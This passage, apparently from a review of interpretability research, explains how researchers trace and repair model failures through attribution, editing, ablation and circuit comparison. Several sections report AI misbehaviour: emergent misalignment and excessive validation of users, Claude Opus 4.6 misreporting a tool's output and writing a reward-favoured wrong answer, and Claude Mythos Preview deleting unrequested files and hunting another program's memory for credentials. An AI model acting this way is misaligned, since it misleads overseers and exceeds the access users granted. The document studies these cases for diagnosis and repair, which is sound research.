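Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over all the prompt tokens and average the differences over many pairs of completions. Taking the difference reduces the influence of latents that support both completions, such as those that help the model write English sentences.

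A latent with a large gradient gets a score of zero if its activation is exactly average. Strengthening that latent might produce the harmful answer very effectively, but the latent didn't produce this one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore distinguish attribution from methods that use only the gradient, which find latents that could cause a completion whether or not they did. For the same reason, they recommend calculating attribution on text the model wrote itself rather than text someone else supplied.

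The formula can also detect some faults of omission, which the Ochiai score misses. For example, if g · d is +0.4 and the latent's activation is 3 below its average, the score is again +1.2. Such a latent would normally make the harmful answer less likely, but it is less active than usual on this prompt.

The approximation holds only if the slope stays roughly constant between a · d and ā · d. On the flat part of a sigmoid, it gives a number that is far too small, as in the example above. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as a possible refinement but use the simple formula. They then check the results by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction in the activations while the model writes new answers.

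### Two misbehaviours and one latent

The researchers began with a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Such training can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to health, which is called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, then selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. The tokens most similar to these latents' directions included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

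For comparison, the researchers selected another 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved model. They then steered with each latent individually, subtracting it from the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved and adding it to the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the answers. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, in both directions, and their average effect was larger.

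The other model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The comparison for this model used 148 pairs of completions and gave the same result.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing say this is expected, because only attribution takes the bad completions into account. The result is still useful because the scores could have failed this test. Attribution estimates the effect of a small removal on text already written, whereas steering adds or removes a direction while the model writes new text. But the researchers steered with one latent at a time, which doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour the 100 latents explain together, or whether a few of them would be enough.

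The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, had the highest attribution in both cases. When they added it to the well-behaved models, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than with any other latent on either list. Its most similar tokens include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and the web pages that activate it most are long, emotional political arguments.

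It is surprising that one direction is involved in both villainous answers and excessive agreement with users. Perhaps both are exaggerated ways of responding. The grading may also explain part of the result, because GPT-5 described the text produced by steering with this latent as aggressive and incendiary, and a grader looking for misalignment will naturally mark such text down. The 53% therefore shows that the latent can produce misaligned text in a model that was behaving well. The evidence that it did so in the model trained on bad health advice comes from the attribution score and from steering that model.

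### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's earlier method compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Researchers ranked the latents by how much their activations had changed, then steered with the top-ranked ones to see which affected behaviour. They ranked the latents first because steering with all two million and grading the results would take too many resources.

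OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* tested the 1,000 latents at the other end of the ranking, whose activations had fallen most after training on bad advice. The latent that had fallen furthest was also the best at reversing the misalignment. Adding it back at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. On web text, this latent activates on instructional and explanatory writing. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

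Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to cause bad behaviour when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. The misaligned-persona latents whose activation had risen could both restore good behaviour and cause bad behaviour. OpenAI concludes that some latents drive the misbehaviour while others protect against it. Both types would be part of the fault, because the failure depends on the drivers being active and the protectors being inactive.

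Comparing two models can reveal the causes of a failure, but only if the relevant activations changed a lot during fine-tuning, and a large change needn't have anything to do with the failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this to become a greater problem when fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once. The method also can't explain a fault that both models share. In Qwen, the push towards a minus sign at layer 78 was already in the base model, so comparing the two versions would not have highlighted it. Attribution needs only the model that fails, provided that it sometimes succeeds on the same prompts.

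### Tracing misbehaviour before release

Developers now use some of these methods on their most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, describes an investigation of apparent dishonesty. In automated tests, the model sometimes misreported the output of a software tool. Once, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

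Features related to deception were active in the transcript, which suggested that the model was lying. Anthropic then computed an attribution graph, which traces an output back through the features that influenced it. The graph contained two competing mechanisms. One promoted 492, the number in the tool's result. The other promoted an answer that the model had computed while processing the question, before it called the tool, and this mechanism determined the output. Anthropic concluded that the model misreported the result because it used its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

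The deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so Anthropic believes that the model recognised the discrepancy afterwards. Someone who looked only at which features were active during the episode could easily have concluded that the deception features caused the output, even though the output came first. However, the graph describes a single episode, and its connections are estimates.

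Another case had a known cause. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48. The training data wrongly gave the answer as 48, and the model had received a higher reward for writing it. An attribution graph traced the answer to a feature, labelled "say 48", that was active while the model was still processing the problem. In the terms used earlier, the wrong label was the cause, the memorised answer was the fault, and writing 48 was the failure.

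In April 2026, Anthropic reported less clear-cut results for earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which had taken destructive actions such as deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action, let the model continue, and steered it with various directions to see which changed its behaviour. Directions associated with calm, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common and reduced deliberation beforehand. Directions for frustration or paranoia, and for traits such as perfectionism, had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared without steering, with activations for calm higher than usual and those for rigour lower just before a destructive action.

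In another session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the environment lacked the credentials for signing. The model searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search and may have driven it. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model searched less and pursued the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made a forbidden action more common, and further strengthening made it less common.

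Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the action and the fact that the action is wrong. Whether or not that is correct, these curves are a problem for attribution, because the formula assumes a constant slope and the response first rises and then falls. A positive score would be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change, which also matters for anyone who hopes to repair a model by changing the component that a trace identifies.

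Anthropic had trouble explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour. The effect of a feature often changed during training, so a rise in its activation didn't reliably mean more of the behaviour it had once promoted. In several cases, searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the bad behaviour worked better. This suggested to the researchers that training had directly reinforced closely related actions rather than changing a general mechanism.

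### The need for examples

All of these traces began with behaviour that someone had already seen or specified. A direct logit contribution requires two tokens to compare, and ablation requires a task on which to measure the damage. Patching and ACDC require prompts that bring out the behaviour and altered versions that don't. Attribution across completions requires a model that behaves sometimes well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. Xu similarly complains that the usual way of finding circuits requires researchers to name a capability before they can start looking for it.

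Tracing a behaviour requires examples of it, which are easy to get when a model fails often. Anthropic's automated tests produced the misreported tool result before anyone computed an attribution graph, and 35 pairs of completions were enough to find latents behind emergent misalignment. Examples are much harder to get for a network with a backdoor, because a developer who doesn't know that a white square triggers it has no marked images to patch and no wrong answers to attribute.

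## Whether locating a fault shows where to repair it

A developer who has traced a failure to a component may be able to fix the failure by changing that component. That depends on what the trace showed, because "the model does this in layer 20" can mean at least four things.

A component carries information about a behaviour if someone could predict the behaviour from the component's activations. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. A component contributes to the behaviour if its output makes the behaviour more likely, and it is necessary if the behaviour stops without it. A component is a lever if changing it changes the behaviour in the way the developer wants.

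One of these claims can be true of a component when another is false. A neuron that detects smudged digits can carry information about failures without contributing to them. An attention head can contribute to a failure without being necessary for it if another head does the same work. A layer that the model needs for every sentence is necessary for its wrong answers too, but deleting it won't correct them. The place where a change corrects a mistake needn't be where the mistake arose, since a strong enough signal added late in the network can outweigh an earlier error. Some backdoors still work after a developer resets the weights that reveal them.

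### Editing a fact where the model stores it

Researchers first tested the step from location to repair on facts. A developer may want to correct one fact in a language model without retraining it, and the argument for editing a particular layer goes like this:

1. Restoring this layer's activations brings back the right answer, so the activations carry the fact.
2. If a layer's activations carry a fact, the layer's weights store it.
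3. A fact is easiest to change in the weights that store it.
4. So the developer should edit this layer.

Activations are doubtful evidence of which weights store a fact, because a layer can pass on what an earlier layer retrieved. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

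They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the input instead of changing its text. In their example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations of a few neighbouring MLPs at one token. If the probability recovered to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 0.54.

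They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that earlier researchers had designed with the help of causal tracing. ROME changes one weight matrix W in one MLP:

new W = W + u vᵀ

For an input k, the edit changes the matrix's output by u multiplied by the dot product v · k. ROME chooses v to make this dot product large for the subject of the fact and small for most other inputs, and chooses u to make the model give the new answer. In GPT-J, it edits layer 6 by default because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early layers.

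Each edit replaced a true answer with a false one. The main measure, the rewrite score, was the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit that raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 would score 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90. Hase and colleagues also checked whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left answers about similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in should not change its answer for Marseille.

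Edits at a layer generally worked no better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer, although they should have if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

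ROME alone may not be a fair test, because its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it explained at most a further 3.2%. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

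Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see some use in causal tracing, since it helped show which token's activations matter. They warn that the result may not extend beyond short English prompts and two models, both small by current standards.

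Inferring a fault's location from a successful edit is no safer than inferring where to edit from the fault's location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a case where edits seemed to confirm a location. But when they searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen locations, it could work as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. Fixing a failure by editing layer 20 is therefore little evidence that the failure came from layer 20.

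### Better locations

The trouble may lie with causal tracing rather than with localisation in general. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods that measure effects on the output tend to find the wrong part of the mechanism. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLPs first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. These later components affect the output most directly, so tracing tends to select them. But changing them leaves the sport in the residual stream, so the model can still use it to answer a differently worded question.

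Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers by training a probe on each layer's activations to predict an athlete's sport, then choosing the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. They then trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to give false sports for selected athletes. They compared training only the lookup layers with training components selected by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, or the whole model.

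When the researchers asked about the sports in multiple-choice form, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the other models. The researchers also tried to undo the edits by retraining the models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

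This is a good reply to Hase and colleagues, but it also supports their point, because edits guided by output-based tracing often did no better than training the whole model. The relearning result also comes from a single task, because on the others the facts were too easy or too hard to relearn for the test to separate the methods.

Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with known storage locations. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing methods for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, and checked which weights had changed.

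The researchers scored each method by the probability that its changes would rank a randomly chosen storage weight above a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's outputs suggested that the method had removed the addresses almost completely. A simple method scored 0.915, which is hardly surprising because the researchers had restricted it to the correct weights. When they tried to recover the forgotten addresses by further training, this method also leaked the fewest. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

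Knowing where a model holds a piece of knowledge can help remove it, at least when the knowledge is stored in particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues confined each person's details to chosen weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may spread knowledge more widely. Ordinary training may also mix that knowledge with knowledge the developer wants to keep. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests three unlearning algorithms on the same data and varies only the model. With all three, models whose representations overlapped less lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to retain.

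According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), edits made in one language often fail to carry over to others, even when the layer is chosen separately for each fact. The edit may change the right layer but move the other language's activations in the wrong direction. Training also changes which components matter, so a location can go out of date while a developer is using it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting some of the components that will matter after that training.

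Facts may also be a special case. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses toxic text and differences in how toxically a model writes about different groups of people. The system finds the word at which the text turns toxic, changes the weights to favour a harmless alternative, and reverses the change if the new text is more toxic overall. It was tried with two editing methods, one that changes MLPs in the middle of the network and one that changes the final matrix, which produces the logits.

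To see where toxicity arose, they set the output of one MLP at a time to zero and measured how much less toxic the text became. In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effect was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and editing the middle layers reduced bias by 99.5%, compared with 80.0% for editing the final matrix. In Qwen2.5-3B, the largest effect was near the end, and editing the final matrix reduced bias by 87.9%, compared with 77.8% for editing the middle layers. Here the location matched the better repair, but they tested only two models, and the editing methods differed in their algorithms as well as in where they acted.

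### Sign errors in five models

The example of the wrong minus sign in Qwen's determinant comes from a much larger test of whether location predicts repair. Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,528 sign errors and 1,725 correct answers from five open models working on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, a method from calculus. They used 1,000 of these 3,253 cases to choose the layers and the intervention, and kept the rest for testing. They recorded their predictions before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 checks passed. The study is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed.

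The researchers replayed each solution up to the token before the sign. After every layer, they converted the residual stream into logits, as though the model had to choose the sign at that point. In 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear preference for one sign, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over the alternative peaked in the last quarter of the network. The lead mostly peaked there for correct signs too, except in Gemma-3-27B's determinants. The same layers produced both correct and incorrect signs, so there was no separate error-making part to remove.

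Two kinds of layer write the sign. A "stamp" pushes towards one particular sign whatever the model writes, while an "amplifier" strengthens whichever sign the model already favours. The researchers told them apart by looking at cases in which the model wrote a plus. In correct determinants of this type, layer 75 of Qwen pushed towards a minus by 1.02 logits on average, so it is a stamp. Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B pushed towards the plus by 3.38 logits, and it also strengthened minus signs when the model wrote those, so it is an amplifier. All the stamps pushed towards a minus. The researchers suspect this is because mathematical text marks negative numbers with a sign but usually leaves positive ones unmarked.

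They then tried to change the wrong minus signs by altering the outputs of the chosen MLPs:

new output = output − α (output · d) d

Here d is a unit vector that represents "minus" as opposed to "plus". With α = 1, the formula removes the part of the output that lies along d. With α = 3, the largest value used, it reverses that part and doubles its size.

At that dose, the intervention flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors (93%) in Llama's integrals, which is the best result but also one of the smallest samples. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small-24B, the rate ranged from 24% to 70%. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft, it was about 4% on both tasks, even though 97% to 100% of Phi-4's errors peaked in the last quarter of the network. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure from their first batch of cases, so some of the 23 successful checks were correct predictions that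 the intervention would not work.

Phi-4 is hard to repair because about 15 of its layers write the sign, and they write it strongly. On determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits. Replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with their averages lowered that lead by only 1.34 logits.

Agarwal and colleagues' results don't fit well with their conclusion that stamps yield to this intervention and amplifiers resist it. Llama, which they describe as a pure amplifier, has the highest flip rate, and Qwen, their clearest stamp, has a moderate one. The number of layers involved and the size of the lead explain Phi-4's result better. Mistral is harder to explain. Ablating its five chosen layers together had almost no effect on the sign, so those layers aren't necessary for it, yet reversing the minus direction in them flipped 69 of 91 wrong signs in its integrals.

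### Self-repair

Ablating a single sign-writing layer did very little in any of the models, except at the end of Llama. Ablating five together lowered the wrong sign's lead on Llama's determinants by 4.25 logits, more than ablating any of 40 random sets of five layers did. Duplication could explain some of this, since each layer contributes little if several do the same job. But components can also change what they do when another is missing, which researchers call self-repair.

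*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in models recalling facts. Knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. This was surprising because layers aren't removed in normal use, so there seemed to be no reason for training to produce such compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads in several models, on ordinary training text, though the compensation was partial and noisy.

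In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads copy that name to the output. Over such sentences, the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57 on average. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so someone who ablated only the three main heads would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

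Backups are hard to find, because a backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's importance twice:

score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it while they are present

If removing a head has an effect of 0.02 at first and 0.60 once the main heads are gone, the head's score is 0.58. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result depended on which heads were missing, and the figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. But the method needs a list of main heads to start from, so it can complete a circuit but not find one from scratch.

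Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons gradually, where an ablation would have removed it all at once, and measured what other neurons and directions contributed to the correct verdict. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution followed a straight line:

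contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the neuron would contribute without the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model the neuron contributes −1.5, which counts against the verdict. Without the core signal it contributes +0.5. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like compensation for the missing signal.

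Of 81 neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the neurons and directions with negative slopes counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that the researchers had not used for fitting, which is hard to reconcile with a switch that turns on at some threshold. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three are unexplained, so the researchers' claim that self-repair has a single mechanism is probably premature.

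Either account has much the same practical consequence for a developer. A small effect after an ablation doesn't prove that the component had a small role, and removing a faulty component may not fix the failure, because other components may compensate. Layer 77 of Qwen, which opposes the minus stamps, looks rather like a counterweight. If it is one, weakening the stamps would also weaken the opposition to them, and the repair would achieve less than the stamps' own contributions suggest. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

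### Testing a repair

Because locating a fault may not guarantee a repair, the developer has to test the repair itself on failures that weren't used to find or make it. Hsu and colleagues used 42 prompts to repair their models and 1,886 others to evaluate them. Agarwal and colleagues started with 206 determinant errors from Qwen and dropped 59 whose matrices were among the cases they had used to design the intervention.

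The new cases should also differ in form. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother language. When asked what her mother language was not, they also answered "English" with great confidence. An edit like this would pass a test that used only the original question. For knowledge that a developer wants to remove, the relearning tests by Guo and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues are harder to pass than any test that only rewords the question.

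A repair needs matched random controls, just as an ablation does. In the sign study, subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the minus direction clearly matters, but this doesn't show that the chosen layers do. Given Wang and Veitch's result, supporting a claim about location requires comparing the repair with equally well-optimised edits at random locations. Guo and colleagues included this type of control by training randomly chosen components with the same number of weights.

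Finally, the developer has to measure how much the repair damages answers that were already correct. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on their few dozen prompts reduced bias by 84% to 97%, but did so by leaving the models barely able to write. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by between 407% and 29,620%.

Agarwal and colleagues applied their strongest dose to correct signs as well as wrong ones. On determinants, the intervention changed the following percentages of signs:

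| Model | Wrong minus signs | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39 | 59 | 10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34 | 63 | 79 |
| Phi-4-14B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 | 42 | 0 |

In Llama and Qwen the intervention is precise in that it changes no correct plus signs. But it affects minus signs whether or not they are wrong, and in every model except Phi-4, where it does almost nothing, it changes a larger share of the correct minus signs than of the wrong ones. Llama solved 80.9% of its determinants without the intervention, so subtracting this direction whenever the model writes a sign would probably spoil far more answers than it corrected.

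## When two circuits count as the same

Suppose Alibaba retrained Qwen-2.5-72B from a new seed, and researchers traced the wrong minus sign in the new model to layers 60 and 64 instead of 75 and 78. The new model might produce signs differently, or the search might give different results even when repeated on the same model. Before comparing two models, we therefore need to know how much the results vary between searches of one model.

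### Repeated searches of one model

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from uncommon to very common, or from a weighted mixture of all four. The copying rule is the same in every band. They ran ACDC, the algorithm that removes connections one at a time, three times per model under each of these five conditions, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

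They measured how much two circuits overlap with the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different means. In that model, no more than 27% of the connections for any band turned up in all three searches.

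These differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. When the researchers tested a circuit on the words from another search in the same band, its accuracy was on average 99% to 102% of its accuracy on the words from its own search. They also took the connections that ACDC had selected under only one condition and added them to the connections common to all five. Depending on the model, the extra connections improved accuracy under the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as they did under their own. If they did something special for rare words, they should have helped little with common ones.

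The connections common to all five conditions achieved only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. But the connections found under at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million weights.

Redundancy could explain this pattern. Suppose either of two paths can carry the word the model has to copy. If ACDC tests path A first, removing it does no harm, so ACDC discards it and path B becomes necessary. With a different set of words, path A's measured effect might be just above the threshold, and ACDC would keep it and discard path B. The two circuits would differ even though the model was the same. The results don't show whether Pythia contains several complete pathways or ACDC is choosing among nearly equivalent sets of connections.

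These results could also have come from a test that cannot detect differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tried the method on a case with a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt to indicate which applied. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the opposite. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in four-layer models trained to have them.

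Coarse tests can hide how much circuits differ. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search discarded. Keeping them raised the measured accuracy of the core, meaning the connections common to all five conditions, by 22 to 85 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4b, the core copied correctly about 12% of the time without the extra connections and about 97% of the time with them.

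Connections specific to one condition helped slightly more under that condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage vanished when the researchers replaced discarded activations with zeros, but doing so also reduced the larger models' accuracy almost to nothing, which left little to compare. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all word positions at once, so the experiment could have missed differences between positions. Still, a smaller repetition on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, and together the two experiments are good evidence that circuits can be wired differently and still use the same mechanism.

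Circuits with similar wiring can also use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that in the task with Mary and John, a single head kept its general role but carried different signals when the sentence template changed.

### One circuit for unrelated tasks

If a circuit describes how a model adds numbers, it should recur from one addition problem to the next and differ from the circuit for an unrelated task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, on six tasks including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, the researchers selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples.

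With attention heads and MLPs as the units, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, so the same components recurred. But they weren't specific to the task, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With individual neurons as the units, the task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried in one model, gave results similar to those for neurons.

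This is partly because every task needs some of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The attribution method affected the circuits more than the task did. The figures above come from EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two inputs. The researchers also used RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two teams using different methods on the same model and task could therefore find circuits that overlap less than those one team finds for addition and a science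 quiz.

A comparison between training runs should at least keep the method, the units and the cut-off the same. It also needs two baselines: the overlap between repeated searches of one model, and the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Without the second baseline, researchers might report that two models share an addition circuit when the models share only the MLPs they use for every task.

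### Rival explanations of one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one circuit would meet the usual criteria if the search were exhaustive. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, so the result would not depend on the quality of the search, as it could in a large model. One network computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

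There is more than one way to compute exclusive-or from simpler steps:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas give the same output for all four possible inputs but have different intermediate values. If A and B are both 1, "A or B" in the first formula is 1, while both bracketed terms in the second are 0. It seems one could tell which formula a network uses by looking at its neurons.

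Méloux and colleagues tried both usual strategies. In the first, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret its neurons. This yielded several sub-networks that each computed exclusive-or perfectly, and several consistent ways to assign logical steps to the neurons of a single sub-network. In the second, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate values. They test a match by replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both of the algorithms tried for exclusive-or passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the same network.

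They count two explanations as incompatible if both aim to explain the same behaviour at the same level of simplification, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, incompatible explanations met the criteria at every stage. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with the size of the network.

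Some of this ambiguity comes from how freely researchers may match activations to the steps of an algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses causal scrubbing, a test that replaces an activation with its value on another input that the interpretation treats as equivalent. In one example, the test gives a perfect score to two interpretations with the same outputs but different internal steps. Allowing only linear matches between activations and steps distinguishes them in this case, but that helps only if linear matches are the right ones to require.

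Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one might accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps control it. Accepting any such explanation is reasonable for a developer who wants a working repair and will test it anyway. It is less satisfactory for someone asking whether a fault has moved between two training runs, because a fault can only move if it had a single location to begin with.

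### Features that change with the autoencoder's seed

Describing circuits in terms of features would avoid some of these problems if every search found the same features. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. It was worse for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the most active latents for each input, than for an older type that penalises activity. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

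The other 70% may still reflect structure that recurs across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a separately trained autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But as a group they reflected subspaces that recurred, which each autoencoder divided into features differently.

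For example, one person might describe a position on a map as 1 kilometre east and 3 kilometres north, and another as 2.83 kilometres north-east and 1.41 kilometres north-west. Both descriptions are right, and either pair of directions can locate any point on the plane, but the pairs have no direction in common. Similarly, if a failure depends on activity in such a plane, two autoencoders could attribute it to different features and both be roughly correct.

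OpenAI's "provocative" feature had large effects when researchers added it to well-behaved models, so it is probably not one of the unstable features with little influence. But a developer who finds a single latent behind a failure should check whether an autoencoder trained with another seed learns it too.

### Relabelling a network without changing it

Two separately trained models present a further difficulty, because they can do the same thing in the same way and still have different weights. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons, each of which applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

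f(x) = 3 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

When x is 2, the first neuron's activation is 2, the second's is 1, and the output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. If we swap the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations appear in the opposite order, but the output is still 4 because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The neuron that lowers the output is now first instead of second. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

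One can also multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

0.3 · ReLU(10x) = 3 · ReLU(x)

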